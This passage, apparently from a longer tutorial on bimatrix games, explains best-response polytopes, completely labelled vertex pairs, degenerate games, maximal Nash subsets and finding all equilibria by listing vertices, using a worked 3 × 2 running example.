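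Two vertices are joined by an edge when they share all but one of their labels. Three edges leave a, and moving along each one drops a different label. Dropping label 1 means introducing row 1 while keeping the columns tied, and leads to b. Dropping label 4 means putting more weight on row 2, so that only column 5 remains a best response, and leads to pure row 2. Dropping label 5 similarly leads to pure row 3.

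### Ties that do not give a vertex

The submatrix formula starts from a known vertex, and applying it to an arbitrary choice of rows and columns can produce a point outside the polytope. For example, rows 1 and 3 both give a payoff of 3 against y = (1/2, 1/2), but neither is a best response because row 2 gives 3.5. Von Stengel discusses this mixture in his 2021 exposition.

The submatrix of A with rows 1 and 3 is invertible, and the solution (1/6, 1/6) has positive entries and an apparent payoff of 3. Only the inequality for row 2 shows that this point lies outside Q, since its left-hand side is 2·1/6 + 5·1/6 = 7/6, which is greater than 1.

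P has five labels, and there are ten ways to choose three of them. Six choices give the vertices in the table. The other four fail for different reasons:

- Labels 1, 2 and 5 require row 3 alone to make column 5 a best response. Column 5 pays 0 against row 3, so the equation reads 0 = 1 and has no solution.
- Labels 1, 3 and 4 give (0, 1/2, 0), where the left-hand side for column 5 is 2.
- Labels 2, 3 and 5 give (1/2, 0, 0), where the left-hand side for column 4 is 3/2.
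- Labels 2, 4 and 5 give (1/2, 0, −1/6), which has a negative entry.

A candidate is a vertex of the polytope only if its equations have a unique solution, its coordinates are nonnegative and all the remaining payoff inequalities hold. In Q, five of the ten pairs of labels pass these tests. The tie between rows 1 and 3 fails, as do labels 3 and 5, whose equations have no solution. Each of the other three pairs combines a pure column with a row that is not a best response to it.

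### Constraints that never bind

Some pure strategies are never best responses, so their payoff inequalities never bind. This is true of column 5 when its payoff t in row 2 is less than 2. With t = 1, column 5 pays (2, 1, 0) against the three rows and column 4 pays (3, 2, 3), so column 4 is better whatever the row player does. The left-hand side of column 5's inequality, 2x₁ + x₂, is then at most 2/3 on P, and it would have to equal 1 to bind. As t falls from 4 to 2, the triangular facet with label 5 shrinks to a point. Below 2 the facet is gone, and P is a tetrahedron whose vertices are the origin and the three pure strategies.

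A pure strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy of the same player, possibly mixed, pays more against every choice by the opponent. Suppose that a mixed strategy x̂ strictly dominates row i. For any nonzero point y of Q,

(Ay)ᵢ < x̂ᵀAy ≤ x̂ᵀ1 = 1.

Suppose a mixed strategy x̂ strictly dominates row i. Then (Ay)ᵢ < x̂ᵀAy ≤ 1 for every nonzero y ≥ 0 with Ay ≤ 1. The first inequality is strict because x̂ has a higher payoff than row i in every column and y has at least one positive entry. The second follows from Ay ≤ 1 because the entries of x̂ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The constraint (Ay)ᵢ ≤ 1 also holds strictly at the origin, so it never binds. The converse is also true, and von Stengel identifies the inequalities that never bind with the strictly dominated strategies.

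The dominating strategy may have to be mixed. If row 2 of A were (1, 4) instead of (2, 5), neither row 1 nor row 3 alone would dominate it, because it would yield more than row 3 in column 4 and more than row 1 in column 5. But an even mixture of rows 1 and 3 yields (1.5, 4.5), which is better in both columns. Label 2 would disappear from Q, which would have four sides instead of five. The point (1/6, 1/6), which row 2 excluded before, would become a vertex with labels 1 and 3, because row 2 would yield only 2.5 against the even mixture of columns, while rows 1 and 3 yield 3.

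A dominated strategy still has a vertex in the player's own polytope. With the new payoffs, pure row 2 still corresponds to the vertex (0, 1/4, 0) of P, because B has not changed. The inequality for row 2 is redundant only in Q.

Strictly dominated strategies also occur in games with random payoffs and do not make a game degenerate. Ickstadt and colleagues note that one can omit them. Omitting column 5 when t = 1 leaves P unchanged but removes a coordinate from Q, which becomes a line segment. In a nondegenerate game, every inequality that binds somewhere defines a facet, so each polytope has m + n facets, minus one for each opposing strategy that is never a best response.

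## How pairs of vertices give the pure and mixed equilibria

In an equilibrium, every pure strategy of a player is either unplayed or a best response to the other player's strategy. Each player's point is labeled with that player's unplayed strategies and the opponent's best responses to it. Finding equilibria therefore means finding two points whose labels together cover all the pure strategies of both players.

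### Completely labelled pairs

A pair (x′, y′), with x′ in P and y′ in Q, is *completely labelled* if every number from 1 to m + n is a label of x′ or of y′. The central theorem is that every completely labelled pair of nonzero points becomes a Nash equilibrium after rescaling, and every Nash equilibrium comes from exactly one such pair.

The proof starts with a completely labelled pair of nonzero points (x′, y′) and a row i with x′ᵢ > 0. Since x′ does not have label i, y′ must have it, so (Ay′)ᵢ = 1. The payoff inequalities require every entry of Ay′ to be at most 1, so row i is a best response to the rescaled strategy y. The same argument applies to every row and column that the players use, so the rescaled strategies form an equilibrium by the best-response condition.

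For the converse, let (x, y) be a Nash equilibrium with best-response payoffs v to the column player and u to the row player, and let x′ = x/v and y′ = y/u. If a row has probability zero, x′ has its label. If a row has positive probability, it is a best response, so y′ has its label. The same holds for the columns with x′ and y′ exchanged, so the pair is completely labelled. No other scaling works, because a payoff inequality binds only where the ray through y leaves Q, so every other point of the ray in Q lacks the labels of the rows in the support of x.

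If a pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, the missing labels identify the pure strategies that a player should stop using. For x = (0, 1/2, 1/2) and y = (1/3, 2/3) in the running game, the column player's best-response payoff against x is 5/2, so x′ = (0, 1/5, 1/5), which has labels 1 and 4. The point y′ is the vertex c, which has labels 2 and 3. Label 5 is missing because the column player uses column 5 although column 4 gives a higher payoff against x.

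The theorem excludes the pair (0, 0), called the *artificial equilibrium*. This pair is completely labelled, since the origin of P has all the row labels and the origin of Q has all the column labels, but it cannot be rescaled to a pair of strategies. Ickstadt and colleagues point out that it is the only completely labelled pair that contains an origin. If x′ is not zero, it lacks some row label, and the origin of Q has no row labels, so (x′, 0) is not completely labelled. The same argument works with the players exchanged.

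### Each vertex has at most one partner

The theorem also holds for degenerate games, although they can have infinitely many completely labelled pairs. In a nondegenerate game, both points of a completely labelled pair (x′, y′) are vertices. No point of P has more than m labels and no point of Q has more than n, but the two points together must have all m + n labels. So x′ has exactly m labels and y′ exactly n, with none in common, and only vertices have that many.

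In the running game, no vertex of P uses all three rows, so no equilibrium does either.

The partner of an equilibrium vertex x′ must have exactly the n labels that x′ lacks. In a nondegenerate game, at most one point of Q has a given set of n labels, so each vertex of P has at most one partner in Q, and vice versa. A mixed strategy therefore appears in at most one equilibrium.

The two supports also have the same size. If the row player uses k rows, x′ has m − k row labels and k column labels. Its partner has the remaining k row labels and n − k column labels. The column player leaves those n − k columns unplayed, and so uses k columns.

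The k rows in the support of x are exactly the best responses to y, and the k columns in the support of y are exactly the best responses to x, so every unplayed strategy gives a strictly lower payoff. The same k rows and k columns define the submatrix of B used to calculate x′ and the submatrix of A used to calculate y′.

A nondegenerate game has one fewer Nash equilibrium than it has completely labelled vertex pairs, because one of those pairs is the artificial equilibrium. Ickstadt and colleagues and *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* both use "equilibrium" for any completely labelled pair, so their equilibrium counts are one higher than the number of Nash equilibria.

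### The equilibria of the running game

To find the equilibria of the running game, we take each vertex of P, write down the two labels it lacks, and look for a vertex of Q that has them.

| vertex of P | labels | labels it lacks | partner in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 0 |
| (1/3, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | (1/3, 0) |
| (0, 1/4, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | none |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | none |
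| a | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | c |
| b | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | d |

Four pairs are completely labelled, so the game has three Nash equilibria:

- In the pure equilibrium, the players choose row 1 and column 4, and each gets 3.
- The pair (b, d) gives x = (2/3, 1/3, 0) and y = (2/3, 1/3), with payoffs of 3 to the row player and 8/3 to the column player.
- The pair (a, c) gives x = (0, 3/5, 2/5) and y = (1/3, 2/3), with payoffs of 4 and 12/5.

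The row player does best at (a, c) and the column player at the pure equilibrium. The polytopes give no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

The vertex for pure row 2 has no partner because the pentagon's edges with labels 2 and 4 do not meet. The column player's only best response to row 2 is column 5, against which the row player would switch to row 3 and get 6 instead of 5. The vertex for pure row 3 has no partner either, because it lacks labels 3 and 5, which belong to parallel edges. The best response to row 3 is column 4, against which the row player would switch to row 1 and get 3 instead of 0.

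One vertex of Q, the one for pure column 5, is also left over. It has labels 3 and 4, so an equilibrium would require a vertex of P with labels 1, 2 and 5. No such vertex exists, because the facets with labels 2 and 5 are the two triangles of the prism, which do not meet. The column player would deviate here, since the row player's best response to column 5 is row 3, and against row 3 the column player gets 3 from column 4 but 0 from column 5.

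A pure strategy whose vertex has no partner can still be part of a mixed equilibrium. Row 2 and column 5 are in the support of both mixed equilibria.

The game in Oyama's slides differs from this one only in B, where the column player's payoff in row 2 and column 5 is 6 instead of 4. The vertices of its P have the same six label sets as in the table, so they have the same partners in Q, and the column player's equilibrium strategies are the same in both games. Only the row player's mixtures change, to (4/5, 1/5, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). The higher payoff therefore does not make the column player choose column 5 more often in these equilibria.

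### Pure and completely mixed equilibria

At a pure equilibrium, both vertices lie on coordinate axes. If the players choose row i and column j, then x′ has label j and every row label except i, while y′ has label i and every column label except j.

This means that aᵢⱼ is the largest entry in its column of A and bᵢⱼ is the largest entry in its row of B. In the running game, the column maxima of A are in row 1 for column 4 and in row 3 for column 5. The row maxima of B are in columns 4, 5 and 4 for rows 1, 2 and 3. Only row 1 and column 4 meet both conditions. Each axis has one vertex apart from the origin, so a nondegenerate game has at most as many pure equilibria as the smaller of m and n.

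In a *completely mixed* equilibrium, both players use all their pure strategies, so neither vertex has a label for an unplayed strategy. Therefore x′ has exactly the n column labels and y′ has exactly the m row labels. In a nondegenerate game x′ has m labels, so such an equilibrium can exist only if m = n. There is at most one, because complete mixing fixes the label sets of both vertices. The running game has none. The column player uses both columns in each of its mixed equilibria, but the row player leaves out a row, which gives b the label 3 and a the label 1.

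Whether an equilibrium is pure depends on which completely labelled pair sits at the origin. Ickstadt and colleagues describe how to transform the polytopes so that a Nash equilibrium and the artificial equilibrium exchange roles. For example, we can move the pure equilibrium of the running game to the origin by using new coordinates that are zero there. For P these are x₂, x₃ and the slack of column 4's inequality, s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃. Solving this equation for x₁ and substituting in the remaining inequalities gives x₂, x₃, s₄ ≥ 0 together with

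2x₂ + 3x₃ + s₄ ≤ 1 (label 1)

8x₂ − 6x₃ − 2s₄ ≤ 1 (label 5).

The same step for Q gives the other payoff matrix. Keeping the old labels, the new game has rows 2, 3 and 4 and columns 1 and 5:

| | column 1 | column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| row 2 | −2, 2 | 9, 8 |
| row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, −6 |
| row 4 | 1, 1 | 3, −2 |

This game also has three Nash equilibria, but now two of them are pure. The old artificial equilibrium has become row 4 against column 1, and (b, d) has become row 2 against column 5. The pair (a, c) is still mixed, with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 on rows 2 and 3 and on columns 1 and 5. An equilibrium is pure when each of its vertices is joined to the origin by an edge. In the old polytopes, b and d are two edges away from the origin. The new polytopes have their origins at the old vertices (1/3, 0, 0) and (1/3, 0), which are neighbours of b and d.

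### The coordination game

In the n × n *coordination game*, both payoff matrices are the identity matrix, so each player gets 1 if both choose strategies with the same index, and 0 otherwise. P is defined by 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, so it is the n-dimensional unit cube, and so is Q.

At a vertex x′ of the cube, every coordinate is 0 or 1. Let S be the set of i for which x′ᵢ = 1. Then x′ has label i for each i outside S, because those rows are unplayed, and label n + i for each i in S, because those columns are best responses. A partner must have the missing labels, which are i for each i in S and n + i for each i outside S. In Q, these labels mean y′ᵢ = 1 and y′ᵢ = 0, respectively, so the partner of x′ is the point of Q with the same coordinates.

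Every vertex therefore has a partner. The cube has 2ⁿ vertices, and leaving out the artificial equilibrium gives 2ⁿ − 1 Nash equilibria, one for each nonempty set S. In each of them, both players mix evenly over the strategies in S, and each expects a payoff of 1/k, where k is the number of strategies in S. Quint and Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate n × n game has more equilibria than this, but the conjecture is true only for n up to 5.

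For n = 2 the rows are 1 and 2, the columns are 3 and 4, and the three equilibria are:

| vertex of P and of Q | labels in P | labels in Q | strategies | payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | row 1 and column 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | row 2 and column 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | even mixtures for both players | 1/2 |

For n = 3 there are seven equilibria, of which three are pure, three use two strategies for each player, and one is completely mixed.

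The number of equilibria depends on the labels as well as the shape of the polytopes. Suppose that the column player in the 2 × 2 game instead gets 1 when the positions differ and 0 when they match, while the row player's payoffs stay the same. This game is a version of *matching pennies*, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match. Both polytopes are still unit squares, but labels 3 and 4 have changed places on P. The vertex (1, 0) of P now has labels 2 and 4, so its partner would need labels 1 and 3, which are on opposite sides of Q. The vertex (0, 1) has no partner for the same reason. Of the nonzero vertices, only (1, 1) still has a partner, so the game has a single equilibrium, in which both players mix evenly.

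### The linear complementarity problem

The same condition can be written without any reference to labels. Let r = 1 − Ay′ and s = 1 − Bᵀx′ be the slacks of the payoff inequalities. Row i has a label at x′ if x′ᵢ = 0 and at y′ if rᵢ = 0, so at least one of the two has label i exactly when x′ᵢrᵢ = 0. For column j the condition is y′ⱼsⱼ = 0. None of these numbers is negative, so all the products are zero exactly when their sums are. Finding a completely labelled pair therefore means finding nonnegative vectors x′, y′, r and s with

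Ay′ + r = 1, Bᵀx′ + s = 1, x′ᵀr = 0, y′ᵀs = 0.

This is a *linear complementarity problem*, a system of linear equations in paired nonnegative variables, where at least one variable in each pair must be zero. In a nondegenerate game, each label appears exactly once, so one variable in each pair is zero and the other is positive. At (b, d), for instance, x′ = (1/4, 1/8, 0) and r = (0, 0, 1/3), while y′ = (2/9, 1/9) and s = (0, 0). At the artificial equilibrium, x′ and y′ are zero and all the slacks are 1.

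The products also measure how far a pair is from equilibrium. If u and v are the best-response payoffs, then

x′ᵀr = (u − xᵀAy)/(uv),

so the sum is the row player's possible gain from deviating, divided by uv. Take pure row 2 and pure column 5 in the running game, where x′ = (0, 1/4, 0) and y′ = (0, 1/6). The slack of row 2 is 1/6, and x′ᵀr = 1/24. Multiplying by uv = 6·4 gives 1, which is what the row player gains by switching from row 2 to row 3.

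Von Stengel's 2002 survey derives the complementarity conditions from linear programming. For a fixed y, the row player's problem is to maximize xᵀAy over mixed strategies x. The *dual* of this problem, a second linear program with the same optimal value, is to minimize u subject to Ay ≤ 1u. A strategy x and a bound u are both optimal exactly when xᵀ(1u − Ay) = 0, so every row with positive probability has payoff exactly u. The column player's problem gives the corresponding condition with Bᵀx and v.

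Adding the two conditions gives a single test on the unscaled polyhedra P̄ and Q̄. For any (x, v) in P̄ and (y, u) in Q̄, the number

u + v − xᵀ(A + B)y

is never negative, and it is zero exactly when (x, y) is an equilibrium with payoffs u and v. Mangasarian used this expression to check whether a pair of vertices is an equilibrium. It also explains why zero-sum games are easier to solve. If B = −A, the term with x and y vanishes, and finding an equilibrium becomes the linear program of minimizing u + v. In other games the term generally remains, and it contains products of the two players' probabilities.

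The two players' variables can be stacked into a single vector z = (x′, y′). Let C be the square matrix with m + n rows that has A in its upper right block, Bᵀ in its lower left block, and zeros elsewhere. The problem is to find z ≥ 0 with Cz ≤ 1 and zᵀ(1 − Cz) = 0. Ickstadt and colleagues note that its nonzero solutions are also the *symmetric equilibria* of a larger game in which each player can choose any row or column of the original game. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same strategy. If one player chooses a row and the other a column, they get the corresponding payoffs from A and B. Otherwise both get 0.

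For the pair (a, c), the stacked vector is (0, 1/4, 1/6, 1/12, 1/6), which rescales to (0, 3/8, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4). Each player of the larger game therefore chooses a row with probability 5/8 and a column with probability 3/8. Given that a player chooses a row, the probabilities are (0, 3/5, 2/5), and given a column, they are (1/3, 2/3). The probabilities 5/8 and 3/8 equalize the payoffs from rows and columns, since a best-response row has payoff 3/8·4 = 3/2 and a best-response column has payoff 5/8·12/5 = 3/2.

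## Games in which too many constraints bind

In a nondegenerate game, each label appears exactly once in a completely labelled pair. A tie in the payoffs can give a vertex of P more than m labels, so a point of Q needs only the missing labels, fewer than n of them, to complete the pair. The points of Q with those labels usually form an edge or a larger face. Every point of that face completes the pair, so the vertex has infinitely many partners.

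### The running game with a tie in row 1

Suppose the column player gets 3 instead of 2 in row 1, column 5, so the first row of B is (3, 3). Q depends only on A, so it remains the same pentagon. In P, the inequality for column 5 becomes 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1, and both payoff inequalities bind at (1/3, 0, 0).

| vertex of P | labels | labels it lacks | points of Q that have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 0 |
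| (1/3, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | the edge from (1/3, 0) to d |
| (0, 1/4, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | none |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | none |
| a | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | c |

The old vertex b has merged with (1/3, 0, 0), which turns the prism into a pyramid. Its base is the four-sided facet with label 1, and the other four facets are triangles that meet at (1/3, 0, 0).

This apex lacks only label 1, which belongs to a whole edge of Q. The ends of the edge rescale to (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3), so row 1 is in equilibrium with every y for which y₅ ≤ 1/3. To check this directly, note that row 1 gives the row player 3 against such y, row 2 gives 2 + 3y₅ ≤ 3 and row 3 gives 6y₅ ≤ 2, while the column player gets 3 from either column against row 1. The pair (a, c) is still an isolated equilibrium, since a has exactly three labels and c exactly two. Three vertex pairs therefore describe infinitely many equilibria,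 which form a segment and a single point.

The tie comes from the order of the moves. Row 1 now gives both players 3 whatever the column player does, like an option to walk away before the column player moves. If the row player stays, the two play the 2 × 2 game of rows 2 and 3, whose only equilibrium is (a, c), with a payoff of 4 to the row player. On the segment, the row player walks away because the column player plans to use column 4 with probability at least 2/3, but the column player never has to carry out this plan. The tie therefore remains if the payoffs from walking away are, say, 3.1 and 2.7 instead.

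### Breaking the tie

If we treat the game only as a pair of matrices, we can raise or lower one of the tied payoffs by a small ε > 0, and the result depends on which we do.

With (3, 3 + ε) in the first row of B, column 5 is the only best response to row 1. The apex splits into two vertices:

- (1/(3 + ε), 0, 0) has labels 2, 3 and 5, so a partner would need labels 1 and 4. Row 1 is not a best response to column 5, so there is none.
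- (1/(3 + ε), 0, ε/(9 + 3ε)) has labels 2, 4 and 5, so a partner would need labels 1 and 3. Rows 1 and 3 tie only at y = (1/2, 1/2), where row 2 pays more.

The whole segment disappears, and (a, c) is the only equilibrium left.

With (3, 3 − ε), column 4 is the only best response to row 1. The apex splits in another direction, into (1/3, 0, 0) with labels 2, 3 and 4, and (1/(3 + ε), ε/(6 + 2ε), 0) with labels 3, 4 and 5. Their partners are (1/3, 0) and d, respectively, the two ends of the old segment. The second vertex rescales to the strategy (2/(2 + ε), ε/(2 + ε), 0), which approaches pure row 1 as ε shrinks. Setting ε = 1 gives the running game, where this strategy is (2/3, 1/3, 0). Only the equilibria at the two ends of the segment survive this change.

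The segment can vanish because the equilibria near its two ends have opposite signs that cancel. Von Schemde develops this criterion for components of this walk-away type in *A Geometric-Combinatorial Approach to Index and Stability in Bimatrix Games*. Small changes to A alone move the segment's far end but don't remove the segment, because the tie is in B.

Adding noise to a degenerate game and solving the result can therefore miss some of the game's equilibria. The equilibria of the noisy game lie close to equilibria of the original, but most or even all points on a segment of equilibria may have no counterpart in the noisy game.

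### Equivalent forms of nondegeneracy

A bimatrix game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than there are pure strategies in its support. Three other conditions are equivalent to this one, and each is useful for a different purpose.

A game is nondegenerate exactly when no point of P has more than m labels and no point of Q has more than n. Under this condition, each vertex forms a completely labeled pair with at most one vertex of the other polytope.

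**The coefficient vectors of the constraints that bind at any point are linearly independent.** This condition guarantees that the square system at a vertex has exactly one solution, which the formulas for the probabilities require. It implies the first condition, because m-dimensional space contains at most m linearly independent vectors.

For the converse, suppose that s constraints bind at a point of P but only r < s of them are independent. The points where all s bind form a face, and this face has a vertex. Since m independent constraints bind at a vertex, at least m − r constraints besides these s must bind there. The vertex therefore has at least s + m − r > m labels.

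At the apex of the pyramid, the four coefficient vectors are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (3, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 0), and four vectors in three dimensions cannot be linearly independent. Any three of these constraints determine the apex, so one vertex has several algebraic descriptions. An algorithm that moves between descriptions may therefore stay at the same vertex. Du (2009) points out in *On the Complexity of Deciding Degeneracy in Games* that the Lemke–Howson algorithm can fail on degenerate games for this reason, much like the simplex method for linear programs.

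**Both polytopes are simple, and no redundant inequality binds anywhere.** This form separates the shape of the polytopes from the list of inequalities that describes them, and both can go wrong. The pyramid has the wrong shape. To see the other failure, raise the row player's payoff in row 3 and column 5 from 6 to 9. The inequalities of Q for the three rows are then

3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1, 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ 1, 9y₅ ≤ 1.

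The inequality for row 2 is two thirds of the one for row 1 plus one third of the one for row 3. It excludes no further points, and it binds only where the other two both bind, at d = (2/9, 1/9). Q is now a quadrilateral, and like every polygon it is simple, but d has the three labels 1, 2 and 3. In the game, row 2 gives the same payoffs as a mixture of rows 1 and 3 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A redundant inequality that binds somewhere always belongs to such a strategy or to one that is *weakly dominated*, meaning that some other strategy never gives a lower payoff. A strictly dominated strategy does not cause this problem, because its inequality never binds.

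These conditions apply to every point, including points that are not part of any equilibrium, so a degenerate game can still have finitely many equilibria. For example, the running game is degenerate if the second row of A is (1, 4) and the second row of B is (4, 4), because both columns are then best responses to row 2. But a mixture of rows 1 and 3 strictly dominates row 2, and once row 2 is eliminated, column 4 always gives the column player a higher payoff than column 5. The only equilibrium is row 1 against column 4.

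One strategy with too many best responses proves that a game is degenerate, but such a strategy can be hard to find. Du proved that deciding whether a bimatrix game is degenerate is NP-complete. A polynomial-time test for degeneracy would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, including many for which none is known.

### Equilibria as products of faces

The segment in the example is a product of two faces, a vertex of P and an edge of Q. The equilibrium set of every bimatrix game is a union of such products. For a set K of labels, let P(K) be the face of P whose points have all the labels in K, and define Q(L) in the same way. If K and L together contain all m + n labels, then every pair in P(K) × Q(L) is completely labelled. Conversely, any completely labelled pair (x′, y′) lies in P(K) × Q(L), where K and L are the label sets of x′ and y′. A polytope has finitely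 many faces, so finitely many products contain all the equilibria.

Strategies within a product are *interchangeable*. If (x, y) and (x̂, ŷ) are two of its equilibria, then (x, ŷ) and (x̂, y) are equilibria too. A set of equilibria with this property is a *Nash subset*, and it is *maximal* if no larger Nash subset contains it. According to *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018), Nash called the maximal ones "sub-solutions".

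In a zero-sum game, the equilibria form one maximal Nash subset, so the players can choose their equilibrium strategies independently. Millham (1974), in *On nash subsets of bimatrix games*, studied a class of games to which some structure theorems for zero-sum games extend. For general bimatrix games, Jansen (1981) showed in *Maximal nash subsets for bimatrix games* that the equilibria form a union of finitely many maximal Nash subsets. Vermeulen and Jansen (1994), in *On the set of (perfect) equilibria of a bimatrix game*, derived the same structure by sorting each player's strategies into equivalence classes.

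The corners of these products are the *extreme equilibria*, the equilibria that come from a pair of vertices. Mangasarian showed in 1964 that they generate all the others, and this follows from the description by faces. If (x′, y′) lies in P(K) × Q(L), then x′ and y′ are weighted averages of vertices of P(K) and Q(L), respectively. Each of these vertices has at least the labels of its face, so every pair with one vertex from each face is completely labelled.

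Rescaling to probabilities changes the weights. The point halfway between the apex (1/3, 0, 0) and a is (1/6, 1/8, 1/12), which rescales to (4/9, 1/3, 2/9). Row 1 has probability 4/9 rather than 1/2 because the column player's payoffs at the two vertices differ.

The definition of an extreme equilibrium varies between papers. *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2017) defines one as a Nash equilibrium that is not a convex combination, or weighted average, of other Nash equilibria. This excludes the mixed equilibrium of the 2 × 2 coordination game, which comes from a pair of vertices but lies halfway between the two pure equilibria. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff, 2025) applies the same test to equilibria together with their payoffs. The pure equilibria give each player a payoff of 1 and the mixed one gives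 1/2, so the mixed equilibrium is no longer a weighted average of the others. The paper proves that, under this definition, the extreme equilibria are exactly the vertex pairs, even if each player may use only part of the usual set of mixed strategies.

The finite list of extreme equilibria is enough to answer some questions about the infinite set. For example, some extreme equilibrium always has the largest total payoff of any equilibrium. Within a product of faces, the row player's payoff is linear in y and the column player's is linear in x, so their sum is largest at a corner. In the game with the tie in row 1, the total is 6 all along the segment and 6.4 at (a, c).

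### Finding the maximal Nash subsets

A *bipartite graph*, whose edges all run between two groups of nodes, helps assemble the extreme equilibria into maximal Nash subsets. One group consists of the vertices of P and the other of the vertices of Q, leaving out the two origins. An edge joins a vertex of P to a vertex of Q if the pair is completely labelled, so each edge represents an extreme equilibrium.

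Suppose U is a set of vertices of P, V is a set of vertices of Q, and a line joins every member of U to every member of V. Then every weighted average of U forms an equilibrium with every weighted average of V. If an average of U lacks some label, at least one vertex in U lacks it, so every vertex in V has that label, and so does every average of V.

A pair of vertex sets is a *clique* of the bipartite graph if every vertex in one set is joined to every vertex in the other. The maximal cliques give the maximal Nash subsets. Winkels proved this description of the equilibrium set in 1979, as did Jansen in 1981. Avis, Rosenberg, Savani and von Stengel used it in 2010 to list the subsets by computer.

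In the game with the tie in row 1, the apex is joined to (1/3, 0) and d, and a is joined to c. The maximal cliques are the apex with (1/3, 0) and d, and the pair (a, c).

Now make both changes at once, with (3, 3) as the first row of B and a payoff of 9 to the row player in row 3 and column 5. The vertex c is gone, and d has labels 1, 2 and 3, so its partners must have labels 4 and 5. The apex and a both do. The graph is a chain from (1/3, 0) to the apex, then to d, then to a, and it has two maximal cliques:

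- The apex with (1/3, 0) and d gives the same segment as before, on which the row player uses row 1.
- The apex and a with d give a segment on which the column player uses (2/3, 1/3) and the row player moves from row 1 to (0, 3/5, 2/5).

The two segments share the equilibrium in which the row player plays row 1 and the column player plays (2/3, 1/3), so together they form one bent line. The players cannot combine strategies from its two ends into an equilibrium, because the row player's strategy (0, 3/5, 2/5) is not a best response to pure column 4. In the interior of the second segment, the row player uses three rows and the column player uses two columns. These numbers would be equal at any equilibrium of a nondegenerate game.

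A connected piece of the equilibrium set, such as this bent line, is a *component*. Its maximal Nash subsets overlap in a chain or a more complicated pattern. The components correspond to the connected pieces of the graph, which are much easier to find than the maximal cliques.

In *A note on bimatrix game maximal Selten subsets*, Belhaiza, Audet and Hansen (2014) analyse a larger, 3 × 4 game from Borm and colleagues, whose equilibria form a single component with a loop. The game has ten extreme equilibria and six maximal Nash subsets. One subset is a three-dimensional solid, on which the row player always uses row 2. The other five are segments that together form a path from one corner of the solid to another. The paper uses a different graph, whose nodes are the extreme equilibria and whose edges join interchangeable pairs, but the graph's maximal cliques describe the same sets.

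Jansen's dimension relations give the size of a maximal Nash subset without a drawing. For an equilibrium (x, y) in the subset's interior, the column player's strategies in the subset have dimension equal to the size of the support of y minus the rank of the submatrix of A with the best-response rows and the columns in the support. For the segment on which the row player uses row 1, this submatrix is (3, 3), which has rank 1, so the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. The corresponding formula for the row player uses B and gives 1 − 1 = 0, a single point. Belhaiza and colleagues note that the formulas require positive payoffs. Subtracting 3 from every entry of B would turn its submatrix into (0, 0), which has rank 0, and the formula would wrongly give dimension 1.

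### What a count of equilibria can mean

In a nondegenerate game, every equilibrium is extreme and forms a maximal Nash subset and a component by itself, so the game has equal numbers of extreme equilibria, maximal Nash subsets and components. These three numbers can all differ in a degenerate game.

| game | extreme equilibria | maximal Nash subsets | components |
|---|---|---|---|
| running game | 3 | 3 | 3 |
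| first row of B changed to (3, 3) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| the same, with 9 in row 3 and column 5 of A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 × 4 game in Belhaiza and colleagues | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The number of extreme equilibria depends on how we write the game down. If we add an exact copy of row 1 to the running game, the pure equilibrium and (b, d) each become a segment, because the row player can split the probability of row 1 between the copies in any proportion. The number of extreme equilibria rises from three to five, while the numbers of maximal Nash subsets and components stay at three. Counting components is therefore a better way to count a game's separate solutions, but equilibria within a component can differ. Along the bent line, for example, the column player's payoff falls from 3 to 12/5.

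Programs list extreme equilibria first, and the Gambit Project's software can then group them into convex sets. According to *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, "enumerating" all equilibria usually means listing every maximal Nash subset by its vertices. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) cites the result that counting is #P-hard in general, even in the nondegenerate case, where the three numbers agree. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

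## Finding all equilibria by listing vertices

Since every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game is a pair of vertices, a program can find all the equilibria by listing the vertices and comparing labels. The most direct version tests every vertex of P against every vertex of Q, which takes 30 tests in the running game. Most of them are unnecessary, because the labels of a vertex determine the labels its partner must have. It is enough to list the vertices of one polytope:

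1. List the vertices of the polytope that has fewer, usually the one of lower dimension.
2. For each vertex except the origin, write down the labels it lacks.
3. In the other polytope, turn the inequalities with these labels into equations and solve them. If there is no solution, or the solution violates another inequality, the vertex has no partner.
4. Otherwise, divide each of the two points by the sum of its entries to get the equilibrium strategies.

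In the running game, Q has five vertices and P has six, so we list those of Q.

| vertex of Q | labels it lacks | equations in P | solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 0 | the origin (artificial equilibrium) |
| (1/3, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | x₂ = x₃ = 0, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 1 | (1/3, 0, 0) |
| d | 3, 4, 5 | x₃ = 0, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 1, 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 1 | b = (1/4, 1/8, 0) |
| c | 1, 4, 5 | x₁ = 0, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 1, 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 1 | a = (0, 1/4, 1/6) |
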